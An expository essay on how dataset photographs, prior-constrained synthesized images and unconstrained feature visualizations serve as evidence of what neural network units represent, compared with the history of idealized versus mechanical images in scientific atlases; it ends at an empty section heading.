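# Idealized and raw images as evidence about what neural networks represent

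## Three kinds of picture and how each is made

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs. When the inputs are images, much of the evidence is pictures. A researcher picks one internal part of the network, finds or makes an image that the part responds to strongly, and infers from the image what the part detects. The method comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. Neuroscientists call an image that a cell responds to strongly the cell's preferred stimulus.

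In a neural network, unlike in a cat's brain, a researcher can compute how a small change to each pixel would alter the response, and can use this to build an image from scratch that produces a strong response. Three kinds of picture are now in common use: photographs picked from a dataset, images synthesized under constraints that keep them looking natural, and images synthesized with no constraint. The three often look quite different, even for the same part of the same network. Researchers disagree about which of them is good evidence, much as the makers of scientific atlases disagreed about whether to draw an ideal type or an individual specimen. The disagreement matters in practice now that people want to base claims about the safety of AI systems on what they find inside those systems.

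### Units, activations and the word "represents"

InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier from 2014 on which researchers did much of the early work. It assigns a photograph to one of a thousand categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network processes the photograph in layers, each of which contains channels. A channel applies one fixed set of weights at every position in the image, producing a grid of numbers that are high where the local patch fits the weights and low elsewhere. One cell of that grid is a neuron. A *unit* is whichever part a researcher chooses to study: a neuron, a channel, or a *direction*, meaning a weighted sum of several neurons. Its *activation* on an image x is a single number, written s(x); for a channel, this is the sum or average of the grid. An input has about 150,000 pixel values, so nobody can inspect the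 function s as a whole, and every picture of a unit is only a sample from it.

Some units are easy to describe. In an early layer called mixed3b, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found units with high activations for curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each has a preferred orientation. If one rotates the image, the activation falls and that of the next unit in the family rises. The curve is the *feature*, the property of inputs to which the unit responds. (Usage varies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the same word applied to directions, to entries in a learned dictionary and to the nodes of a circuit.)

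Saying that such a unit *represents* curves can mean two things. The weaker claim is that it responds selectively to them. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) breaks selectivity into parts that information theory can measure. Here f is the feature, r is the response, H is the uncertainty in a quantity, and I(f; r) is how much knowing either f or r reduces uncertainty about the other. Sensitivity is I(f; r)/H(f), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes. Specificity is I(f; r)/H(r), the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for. A unit that stays at zero when there is no curve and otherwise ranges from 1 to 10 with the curve's brightness is perfectly sensitive to the presence of a curve but much less specific. It also lacks invariance, which requires that other features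 not affect the response once the feature of interest is fixed. All these measures depend on which features the experimenter thought to vary. If the red apples in an experiment are ripe and the green ones are not, the measures can't distinguish a response to color from a response to ripeness.

The stronger claim is that the network uses the response, so that later layers would compute something different without it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate claim, that the information is in a form a later stage could easily read, whether or not any does. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, but that information becomes easy to read only after a great deal of further processing.

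Whether a network uses a unit to handle a concept is a causal question, and the direct test is to intervene on the unit. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports such a test on a scene classifier. Removing the 4 units out of 512 in one layer that mattered most for "ski resort" cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that synthesized images do not reveal whether removing a unit would affect how the network handles the concept. The same is true of photographs, so all three kinds of picture bear directly only on the weaker claim.

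Some philosophers also require that a representation be capable of error. Baker and colleagues discuss a brain area that responds to faces and suppose that it responds in the same way to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. If representing is just carrying information, the area correctly represents "face or outlet". The response can count as a mistake only once somebody says what it is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires the possibility of error alongside information and use, whereas *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a list of criteria can omit it. The same problem arises whenever a synthesized image activates a unit strongly but contains nothing that a person would call the feature. One can count the image either as an error by the unit or as one of the things the unit represents.

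### Photographs sorted by activation

The simplest picture is a *dataset exemplar*. To find exemplars, researchers run every image in a dataset through the network, record s(x) for each, and keep the few images with the highest values. They commonly keep nine, according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019). Since a photograph contains many things, researchers often mark the region where the activation was highest. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) pairs each top image with a colored overlay, redder where the activation is higher, and prompts for the visual property that the overlays consistently highlight. One variant adds images with low activation for contrast.

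Showing only the few images that activate a unit most strongly is a convention, and those images alone can give a false impression of what the unit responds to. To avoid this, Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, divided the range from zero to the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and drew images at random from each.

### Images built by gradient ascent

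The idea of synthesizing the image goes back to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They first considered dataset exemplars, but saw that it was hard to decide how many to keep and to work out what the kept images have in common. They then observed that the search need not be limited to existing images. Because the activation is a function of the pixels, one can look for its maximum directly. They called this activation maximization, though later authors mostly call it *feature visualization*.

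The procedure starts with random noise, each pixel drawn independently. The network computes s(x). Backpropagation, the same calculation that trains networks, then gives the gradient ∇s(x), a list with one entry per pixel that states how much s would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. One moves every pixel a small step in the direction its entry indicates:

x ← x + η∇s(x)

The step size η is a small number chosen by trial and error. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. One repeats the step until further steps barely raise the activation.

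For a unit in the first layer, the best image can be found without a search. There s(x) is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant, so the gradient is w everywhere, and the best image of a given size (vector length) is the weight pattern w scaled to that size. The size has to be fixed because otherwise making the same pattern more intense would raise the activation forever. Erhan and colleagues therefore rescaled the image after each step to the average size of the images in the dataset. So even the original method had a constraint, though a weak one that didn't require the result to look like a real image.

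Deeper units have no such formula, and Erhan and colleagues expected many different local peaks. They tried nine random starting points per unit, on small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the starts no longer led to similar patterns, and they suspected that the method had worked only because the earlier images were so simple.

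On classifiers of full-sized photographs, the plain procedure still raises the activation, often to a very high level, but the resulting image, called an *unregularized visualization*, is mostly fine-grained static. This is partly because layers that skip positions as they scan the image, or that pool neighboring values, leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and each step of the procedure adds those patterns to the image. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) also point to networks' sensitivity to small high-frequency changes, which also makes adversarial examples possible (inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them).

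### Images held close to natural ones

To get something recognizable, one builds in an assumption about what images look like. This is an *image prior*, and the simplest kind is a penalty, or regularizer. Instead of s(x), one maximizes

s(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is large for images that look unnatural and λ sets how much that counts. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and so punishes static. The gradient step now has two parts, one that raises the activation and one that smooths. Some researchers skip the formula and simply blur the image a little before each step.

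Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune explain these methods in terms of probability. If p(x) is the probability of image x under an assumed distribution of images, and R(x) = −log p(x), then maximizing s(x) − λR(x) balances activation against plausibility. Using no prior amounts to assuming that all arrangements of pixels are equally likely, and nearly all of them look like static.

Hand-made penalties capture only local facts about photographs, such as that neighboring pixels tend to be similar. A trained generator captures much more. This second network, G, learns from a large set of photographs to turn a short list of numbers, h, into a realistic image, G(h). In 2016, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* put such a network in front of the classifier under study. The search then adjusts h, a code of 4,096 numbers, rather than individual pixels. To raise s(G(h)), it passes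 the gradient back through the classifier and then through the generator. The search can produce only images that the generator can make, and a single step in h changes many pixels in a coordinated way. The approach is still in use. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) alters a generator's code to raise the activation of units in a network called SimCLR, including one for which the photographs that activate it most contain round objects.

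A newer variant, introduced in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), samples many images instead of optimizing a single one. It draws each image with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)), using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to supply p. At β = 0 this gives ordinary images, and as β grows the samples shift toward images that activate the unit more. Taking the logarithm of that expression and dividing by β gives the penalty formula with λ = 1/β, so the method makes the same trade-off between activation and plausibility.

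A *strong-prior visualization* is any synthesized image that a prior keeps close to natural-looking images, through either a heavy penalty or a generator. No sharp cutoff separates strong priors from weak ones.

### The spectrum from no prior to real photographs

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) arranges all these methods on one scale, by how tightly they restrict the image. The scale runs from unregularized optimization to dataset search, which can be thought of as the strictest prior because it allows only images that someone has collected. Three families of methods fall in between.

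Frequency penalties, including total variation and blurring, are closest to the unregularized end. They suppress static, but they also suppress legitimate sharp edges, which are just as high in frequency. Transformation robustness comes next. At each step, one shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before computing the gradient, so that only patterns that still work after these changes remain. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, changed its scale by at most 5%, rotated it by at most 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, over 2,560 steps. Learned priors, such as trained generators, are closest to the photographs.

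One widely used trick is hard to place on the scale. It adjusts the image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients are the strengths of the waves of different frequencies that add up to the image, and they are first rescaled so that all frequencies carry equal energy. In principle, this changes only the path of the search, not the location of the maxima. In practice, it produces fewer high-frequency patterns even without any other regularizer, so a picture can reflect an assumption about images that is not in the formula being maximized. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were not sure whether the trick only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima. Zhu and Cangelosi use a Fourier method on four networks, including a vision transformer, a newer architecture than InceptionV1.

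According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), loosely constrained images have less connection to how the network behaves on real inputs. Tightly constrained images are realistic but may include things that accompany the feature without being part of it. For one unit in layer mixed4a, *Feature Visualization* shows a set of photographs with the question "Baseball—or stripes?" The stitching on a baseball resembles stripes, so the photographs alone don't show which of the two the unit responds to.

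### Units that respond to several things

All this assumes that each unit represents one feature, but many units don't. Unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that these share. They call such a unit *polysemantic*, and suspect that the network spreads each feature over many neurons to represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition.

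If that is right, single neurons are the wrong units to picture. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that looks for better ones. It approximates the list of activations in a layer, a(x), as

a(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) states how strongly that direction is present in image x. Training pushes most of the fᵢ(x) to zero for any given image. Each dᵢ is an *SAE feature*. Gorton applied the method to an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations, and it split mainly into two directions for single curves and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the pressure toward sparsity, the third grew weaker and the other two stronger. The outcome therefore depends partly on a setting, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises researchers to treat SAE features as one valid approximate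 decomposition and not as the true features. For making pictures little changes, since fᵢ(x) is a number computed from an image and can take the place of s(x) in every procedure above.

### One unit, three descriptions

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune compare the images that several methods produce for the "bell pepper" output unit of CaffeNet, another ImageNet classifier. With no prior, gradient ascent produces high-frequency static that the network classifies as a bell pepper but people would not recognize as a vegetable. With hand-made priors, it produces segments of pepper scattered across the frame. A trained generator gives more natural colors and more realistic overall structure, and its images for CaffeNet's units generally resemble the top photographs from a dataset search.

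Someone who saw only the static might say that the unit responds to a fine texture with no name. The scattered segments suggest shiny green skin, and the generator's image or the photographs suggest a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues leave open which is right. The classifier may have learned only local parts, which would be enough for its task. Or it may have learned the whole pepper, and the optimization may fail to show this because, working pixel by pixel, it can raise the activation more easily by adding another patch of skin than by composing an entire object. The generator's image does not settle the question, since the generator learned from photographs of whole objects and could have produced a whole pepper even if the classifier had learned only parts.

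All these images activate the unit, so each is valid evidence about it. But someone who labels the unit "whole pepper" will not expect it to respond to a heap of peelings, and someone who labels it "pepper skin" will not expect it to respond to static.

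## Ideal types and individual specimens in scientific atlases

Anatomists, botanists and astronomers had to choose between depicting ideal and actual specimens long before anyone made images of units in neural networks. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison studied these choices in atlases, the large illustrated books that set out a discipline's standard objects, such as the bones of the body or the types of cloud. *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) covers atlases from the late seventeenth century to the twentieth. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) organizes the history around three ideals: truth to nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgment.

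Atlases exist because natural objects vary so much. A student who has learned what a liver looks like from one body may be puzzled by the next. Daston and Galison argue that every science therefore needs *working objects*, which are manageable specimens or pictures that the whole field shares. People form concepts from these objects and apply concepts to them, but the objects are not themselves theories. Choosing them also requires first deciding what deserves study, as when seventeenth-century students of motion looked at pendulums rather than air currents. A picture of a unit serves much the same purpose in interpretability, where researchers share a few images and often name the unit after them.

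### Albinus's skeletons and truth to nature

Most eighteenth-century atlas makers thought it a mistake to copy a single specimen with its flaws. Galison (2019), in *Epistemic Virtues*, describes their fear that a botanist might spend his time on moth-eaten or sunburned clovers and never notice the form they had in common. *Truth to nature* meant drawing that common form.

Atlas makers disagreed about how to find the underlying type. Goethe looked for the *typical*, an archetype from which one could derive, at least in thought, every plant or animal of a kind. He held that no single animal could serve as the archetype, and that no single observation was enough to find it, because what one sees depends on the light, the weather and one's mood. Makers of *ideal* images wanted the perfect specimen as well as the common plan. A *characteristic* image showed a real individual that stood for its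 class. This suited diseases, which have no perfect form. Around 1830 the pathologist Jean Cruveilhier published drawings of organs from patients he described individually, including a 25-year-old laundress. The *average* came from measurement. Gottlieb Gluge, in an atlas of 1853, weighed organs to the hundredth of a gram, and he too thought the average pointed to an underlying type.

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published his ideal skeletons in 1747. To get the measurements right, he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, then checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. He also had to correct for perspective. Ambrosio (2015) explains in *Objectivity and Representative Practices across Artistic and Scientific Visualisation* that an artist sees only the middle of a body straight on, so the parts farther from the center look distorted.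 Albinus therefore had his artist, Jan Wandelaar, draw the outline from 40 Rhenish feet (about 12.5 meters) away. Wandelaar looked through a grid of 7.3-centimeter squares and copied what he saw, square by square, onto a sheet ruled the same way. A second grid, with squares a tenth as wide, let him add detail without reintroducing the distortion, though historians disagree about exactly how he used it.

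Albinus's plates show an improved version of the skeleton that stood behind the grids. He had picked a male skeleton of middle height and good proportions, and he corrected its remaining flaws in the drawing, as a portrait painter leaves out a blemish. He saw no conflict between exact measurement and improvement. On Daston and Galison's reading, he believed that the perfect skeleton was as real as any particular one, and that only a person with long experience of particular skeletons could draw it.

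This approach required readers to trust Albinus's judgment, because the plate does not show which features he measured and which he corrected. He also assumed that the perfect skeleton was a man's. Specialists could also grow attached to their ideal types. In 1869 the botanical illustrator Walter Fitch warned other artists, half joking, that if they drew an odd orchid correctly, some authority might call it impossible because it upset a favorite theory. Galison notes that once many scientists were publishing their own ideal hearts, skulls and crystals, the versions began to contradict each other.

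A standard picture could also survive long after better evidence was available. European artists modeled their rhinoceroses on Dürer's 1515 print, with thick armor and a small extra horn on the shoulders. In 1727 Wandelaar had a commission to copy such a picture for a book on the Cape of Good Hope, although the book's text described the animal differently. According to Ambrosio, he made the copy and then added a second picture that followed the text, probably the first to show an African rhinoceros with smooth skin and two horns.

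### Worthington's splashes and mechanical objectivity

The physicist A. M. Worthington found out by accident how far he had been idealizing. In the 1870s he began to study what happens when a drop of liquid hits a surface. The eye can't follow a splash, because each stage blurs into the next, so he let the drop fall in near darkness and lit it with a single spark. An ivory ball, released at the same moment as the drop, set off the spark when it landed on a plate. Lowering the plate a quarter of an inch delayed the spark by about 0.0026 seconds, so he could see a slightly later stage of the splash. He drew what he had seen, repeated the drop until he was satisfied, and moved on to the next stage. One series of 30 drawings covers a twentieth of a second in the splash of a drop of mercury. The drop spreads into a disc with about 24 rays, which join in pairs to make a ring of twelve even lobes.

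By 1894 he had photographic plates sensitive enough to record a spark that probably lasted less than ten millionths of a second. The photographs confirmed many details of the drawings, but the splashes in them were plainly less regular. Worthington, in *The Splash of a Drop*, a lecture from that year, gave two reasons. He went back to his original drawings and found many irregular splashes among them. He had left these out when he compiled the series, because no irregularity ever occurred twice, and his mind had filled with what he called an ideal "Auto-Splash". He had also misperceived some splashes as he watched them. In several cases he had noted "quite regular" for a splash that the camera, working at the same moment, recorded as irregular. When he flashed one of the photographs on a screen, most people reported a symmetrical star and were surprised when they saw the same picture in steady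 light. He thought that an observer attends to a part of the ring where the rays are evenly spaced and fills in the rest from imagination. (He added that the complete darkness needed for photography made it harder to see well, so the comparison was a little unfair to the eye.)

Worthington could explain the regular splash in his drawings. Surface tension makes a ring of liquid break up into evenly spaced drops, which he demonstrated to his audience with a ring of mercury. He could also explain some of the irregularity, because the drop stuck slightly to the glass that held it, wobbled as it fell, and landed flattened or stretched. So the ideal drawing may be a better guide to the forces at work than the photograph, which is the better record of what any one drop did. But the way he had presented the drawings gave readers no way to know that they showed an ideal splash rather than a particular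 one.

Daston and Galison call the ideal that forbade this sort of editing *mechanical objectivity*. It spread from the middle of the nineteenth century and was meant to guard against scientists' habit of seeing what they expected or wanted to see. Scientists were to record individual objects by a procedure, such as tracing or photography, that left no room for judgment. Atlas makers had begun to distrust types before photographs were common in their books, so photography did not create the ideal. Galison's chapter in Padovani, Richardson and Tsou (2015), *Objectivity in Science*, gives the example of Otto Funke, a physiologist in Leipzig. In the 1850s Funke drew the yellowed edges and bent corners he saw through his microscope, although he knew the lenses and the sample had produced them.

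Daston and Galison think that people who held this ideal often preferred a bad picture to a suspect one. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of tissue sections in 1927, removed dust and crack lines from his photographs but left in the tissue's torn edges. He acknowledged that drawings had many advantages but ranked photographs far above them as proof. The larger drawback was that the atlas became less useful for teaching, because students can't learn which peculiarities matter from a set of individual specimens that each show all of theirs.

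Francis Galton tried to portray a type without having an artist choose which features to keep. In 1878 he described how he exposed one photographic plate to the portraits of many criminals in turn to produce the face of the typical criminal. Someone still had to choose the portraits and decide how long to expose the plate to each.

### Reading X-rays

X-ray images needed a great deal of interpretation, although they had appeared to be the perfect mechanical image because no artist could see what they recorded. Rudolf Grashey, whose X-ray atlases began to appear in 1905, knew that some parts of the body left no trace on the plate and that some marks on the plate matched nothing an anatomist could find. If the tube or the patient moved a little, one contour vanished and another appeared. The plate also flattened a three-dimensional body, and the way to learn how this changed the image was to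 X-ray a skeleton with metal tags fixed to parts of it.

Grashey then had to distinguish sick bodies from healthy ones, which vary so much that no single picture could represent them all. He therefore collected the most striking of the rare but normal variations, rather than typical cases, and printed them as "wanted posters" so that doctors would not mistake them for signs of disease.

American surgeons feared that patients would bring X-ray images to court in malpractice suits and that lawyers would treat the images as infallible, even though a careless or dishonest operator could exaggerate a deformity by moving the equipment. A 1900 committee report records this fear, and the American Surgical Association unanimously advised its members to learn to read the images themselves.

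In their 1992 essay, Daston and Galison describe this as a transfer of responsibility from an atlas's author to its reader. In the book it becomes the third ideal, *trained judgment*. It guards against mistaking a flaw in the apparatus, or a harmless variation, for a real effect. Galison mentions astronomers who made magnetic maps of the sun. They could have printed exactly what their instruments produced, but only they could tell which marks came from the instruments, so they used that knowledge. Unlike Albinus, they did not have to be geniuses. A 1941 atlas of electroencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, promised to train the reader's eye until he could diagnose at a glance, though it also recommended measurements wherever possible.

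Trained judgment is also hard for outsiders to check. The experts of the 1940s and 1950s could teach their skill but could not write it down as a rule, so an outsider who doubted an expert's reading of an image had to take the training, trust the expert or find an independent test.

### Specimens that fix a name

Biologists rely on another kind of working object, the *type specimen*, a preserved individual that serves as the reference for a species' name. Daston and Galison class it with the characteristic images and quote an 1866 definition under which it has all the leading characters of its group. They also say that it is usually the first individual of the species discovered, which does not guarantee that it is representative. In his talk, Galison lists ways of choosing a specimen (the most perfect, the extreme, the average) and calls the type specimen "even stranger".

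Under the modern rules of biological naming, a type specimen fixes the name of a species and need not be typical of it. If botanists later decide that one species is really two, the old name stays with whichever group contains the type. Names for units in neural networks often work in a similar way. A researcher who calls something "the baseball unit" after the photograph that activates it most gives colleagues a convenient way to refer to it, but it is a mistake to treat that name as a finding about what the unit responds to.

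### Objections to the three ideals

Daston and Galison deny that the three ideals were stages that science passed through in order. In his chapter for Padovani and colleagues, Galison writes that mechanical objectivity "supplemented but did not eliminate" truth to nature, which in some ways continues to the present. Field guides still show a composite bird, according to a review of the book in *American Scientist* (2008). Faithful portraits of single specimens also existed before the nineteenth century. In 1774 the anatomist William Hunter said that he drew each pregnant womb exactly as he saw it, though he admitted that a composite could show more. He also injected spirits into at least one womb to restore its shape before the artist began.

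Some atlas makers mixed the ideals in a single plate. In 1902 the anatomist Johannes Sobotta based some of his drawings on two or three different tissue samples, as an idealizer would. He then photographed the samples and pieced the cut-up prints into a mosaic to check the drawing against, so that the draftsman could not make "subjective alterations". Daston and Galison find it hard to say whether the result depicts a perfect specimen, an underlying type or neither.

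Reviewers have also asked what the scheme leaves out. The philosopher Martin Kusch reviewed the book in *Objectivity and Historiography* (2009). Ambrosio finds that it says too little about artists, who in her view helped to shape scientific standards by objecting to them. Her main case is Wandelaar, who persuaded Albinus to put landscapes behind the skeletons by arguing that a white background would spoil the light. The backgrounds he drew include a rhinoceros. The reviewer in *American Scientist* notes that statistical analysis was another route to objectivity, and that historians have shown it was just as important as pictures. The book acknowledges that it does not tell the whole history.

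The last objection matters most for neural networks, where a researcher can replace a picture with a statistic computed over a million inputs. Despite these criticisms, the scheme is still useful as a list of errors, each with a remedy and that remedy's drawback. It gives no reason to expect interpretability researchers to adopt the ideals in the same order, or to think that later ideals are better.

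### From atlas plates to pictures of units

Galison connects this history to image priors using the example of the Event Horizon Telescope, a project he has worked with that makes images of black holes from very sparse and noisy data. The astronomers need some prior assumption to get an image at all, but if the assumption is too strong, they may see only what they assumed. To guard against this, the project divided the imaging work among teams that kept their results secret from each other. It also varied the priors and compared the images.

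Offert (2021), in *Latent Deep Space*, makes a related argument about generative adversarial networks, a kind of trained image generator. Astronomers have used one to sharpen noisy pictures of galaxies, but it failed on rare objects that were missing from its training data. Such failures are hard to notice because the generator always returns a coherent picture. Offert finds the same problem in a study that reconstructed what people were seeing from scans of their brains. The images showed recognizable objects when a generator served as the prior, but little more than rough silhouettes without it. Offert builds on Galison's work on scientific images but not on the three ideals, and Galison's talk discusses the opacity of neural networks but not pictures of their units. Matching the ideals with the three kinds of network picture goes beyond both sources, and the match is uneven.

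Strong-prior visualizations resemble Albinus's plates in that they show objects nobody photographed, and the prior removes whatever looks like an accident. Galton's composites may be a closer match, since a trained generator also learns from many pictures by a fixed procedure. But Albinus corrected his skeleton by comparing it with other skeletons, whereas a generator corrects a unit's visualization using photographs rather than other units. That is why the generator's image of a whole pepper did not settle what the bell pepper unit had learned. It is also unclear what would count as an accident in a unit. A cracked rib is an accident because most skeletons don't have one. A unit's response to static is a stable property of the only specimen there is, and there is no larger population of copies that lack it.

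The word "raw" covers two different things when applied to the other two kinds of picture. Mechanical objectivity required a picture to record an individual object as it was and to come from a procedure that left no room for taste. A photograph of a splash came close to meeting both demands, but in work on networks a picture can meet one without meeting the other.

A dataset exemplar meets the first condition because nobody has altered the photograph, but somebody chose it from a collection that somebody else had already selected. An unregularized visualization meets the second because taste plays no part once the search has begun, but it doesn't record an object and looks like nothing in the dataset. Its checkerboard patterns come partly from the layers of the network under study, so they are harder to dismiss as artifacts than Funke's yellowed edges, which came from his lenses and sample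 preparation. Offert, citing earlier work with Peter Bell, regards all feature visualization as highly speculative.

Exemplars also differ from the characteristic images they most resemble. Cruveilhier's cases stood for whole classes of illness, whereas ranking images by activation selects the extremes. An anatomist who illustrated the liver with the nine heaviest on record would be following a strict rule but would give students a false idea of livers. Gorton samples images from every level of activation, which is closer to the approach of the X-ray atlases, which showed many cases across the normal range. In the discussion after Galison's talk, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis went further and said that the methods that work best in practice define a class by the members that only just belong to it. For a unit, these would be images that barely activate it, and the usual set of nine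 top photographs leaves them out.

Whichever picture a researcher uses, someone has to look at it and label it, which calls for trained judgment. Experiments that compare experts with lay people can test whether training helps.

The biggest difference between atlases and networks is that idealized images are easier to check in networks. A researcher can feed any image to a unit, including the idealized one, and read off the activation. Albinus had no instrument for measuring how good a skeleton his engraving showed. Worthington discarded irregular splashes because their irregularities did not recur, but a network with fixed weights gives the same image the same activation every time, so researchers can reproduce an odd response. They can also change one thing at a time. If they suspect that the baseball unit responds to stripes, they can erase the stitching from the ball and see whether the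 activation falls.

Atlas makers tested their apparatus and their observers, as Grashey did with his tagged skeleton and Worthington did by flashing a photograph at his audience. But they could not show a picture to the specimen it depicted and measure its response, as researchers can with a neural network.

Checking that a portrait activates its unit is a weak test. All the pictures of the bell pepper unit activate it, including the static, so they all pass. A high activation does not show which part of a picture the unit responds to, or what the unit does with the vast number of images nobody has tried. Labels are easier to test than pictures. If a unit's "baseball" label is right, striped cloth should leave the unit mostly inactive, which takes a few seconds to check. Anyone who wants to base a safety claim on a label can run the same kind of test, although the inputs that matter in that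 case may be ones nobody has thought of trying.

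## The case for images shaped by a strong prior

Researchers who make idealized images of units are open about idealizing. The abstract of *Feature Visualization* refers to "idealized examples", and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes feature visualization as creating "an idealized image". Albinus justified idealizing by his long experience of skeletons. These researchers argue instead that a photograph contains many things unrelated to a unit's response, and that nothing in a search that builds an image from noise favors adding them. Without a prior, however, the search mostly produces unreadable static. Defenders of idealized images therefore accept a prior to make the images legible, though they disagree about how strong it should be.

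### Causes and correlates

Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show a bird on a branch, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

Gradient ascent changes a pixel only if the change raises the unit's activation, s(x). If the unit responds only to birds, adding a branch doesn't raise s(x), so the finished image should show a bird without a branch. The main argument in *Feature Visualization* is that optimization therefore separates the causes of a response from things that merely correlate with those causes.

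A prior can weaken the argument because it also shapes the image, independently of the unit. A generator that has learned from thousands of photographs that birds sit on branches may add a branch even if the unit doesn't respond to branches. A prior that only favors similar neighboring pixels won't add one. The argument therefore works best for priors that capture only local facts about images, and the pictures in *Feature Visualization* mostly rely on such priors.

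Even with a generator, synthesis can reveal a cause that would probably have gone unnoticed in photographs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned one. They also synthesized videos for a network that recognizes activities, and the frames looked unrelated to each other. Shuffling the frames of real videos made little difference to the network's output. In both cases the synthesized images suggested a hypothesis about the network, and a test on real inputs confirmed it.

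These successes are findings that experts made using the images. They don't show whether the images help people in general tell causes from correlates, which later experiments tested by covering parts of photographs.

### Questions that no fixed dataset answers

Researchers can search for an image that maximizes any formula they can write down, even if nobody has photographed anything like it. For example, they can maximize the sum of two units' activations to see what the units respond to together. *Feature Visualization* combines a unit for black-and-white images with one for mosaics and gets a black-and-white mosaic. Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "castle" and "candles" output units of CaffeNet together and got something like a castle on fire.

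An image that maximizes the unit for hartebeest, a kind of antelope, is likely to activate the unit for impala strongly as well, because the animals look alike. To see how the network tells them apart, one can optimize an image to raise the first activation while lowering the second. One can also start from a photograph and ask how it would have to change to activate another unit.

Carter and colleagues used the same freedom to visualize combinations of activations that occur together across a large dataset. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each one, recorded the activations of all the channels in a layer at one random position, which gave a million lists of several hundred numbers. They arranged the lists on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the lists in each cell, and synthesized an image to match each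 average. They called the result an activation atlas. Each image in it is an idealized picture of an average pattern of activity across a layer, rather than of a single unit.

The atlas led to new predictions about photographs. When Carter and colleagues compared the pictures that supported "grey whale" with those that supported "great white shark", they noticed that one of the shark pictures resembled a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same detector for red stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as "great white shark". A larger baseball changed the classification to "baseball".

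Carter and colleagues repeated the test with ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs. About 2 in 5 photographs switched to the intended class, or about 1 in 2 when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. As a control, they compared each patch with one of random noise, in case the patches worked only by covering up the original object. Patches that other researchers had optimized directly to fool networks worked much more reliably, and Carter and colleagues stress that not every comparison of classes yields a patch that works. But they found their own patches by looking at idealized images and understanding something about the network.

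The atlas can show only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging over a grid cell of the wrong size can hide an important feature.

### One image may show one facet

Synthesis usually yields one image per unit, but a unit may respond to several kinds of thing. Nguyen and colleagues mention a CaffeNet unit that responds to both human and lion faces. Restarting synthesis from different random noise often doesn't reveal the other kinds, because it tends to produce similar images.

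One remedy is to synthesize several images at once and reward them for differing. *Feature Visualization* measures the difference with a method from software that copies artistic styles. For each image, one computes a table G whose entry

G_ij = Σ a_i a_j

multiplies the activations of channels i and j at each position and adds up the products. The table records which features occur together but not where they occur. The *diversity term* is the negative of the similarity between the tables, summed over all pairs of images:

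−Σ_{m≠n} cos(G_m, G_n)

Here cos is 1 when two tables are proportional and smaller when they differ. The search maximizes this term along with the activations.

The diversity term can change how one interprets a unit. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, a single visualization shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has upward curves, so the unit seems to respond mostly to fur. Photographs that activate the unit are broadly consistent with this, and include a spoon whose color and texture resemble dog fur.

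The diversity term is only a partial answer. It can add unrelated details, such as eyes, just to make the images differ, and it doesn't necessarily divide a unit's responses into natural categories. For a unit that responds to balls, for example, it doesn't cleanly produce separate images of soccer balls and golf balls. Nguyen and colleagues also ask how different the images should be, and by what measure, since any answer adds another setting for the researcher to choose. Researchers can instead sort the training photographs into groups and start a search from the average of each group. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that methods based on a dataset can separate a unit's facets more naturally, and that photographs also show what activates the unit weakly.

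### How the priors work

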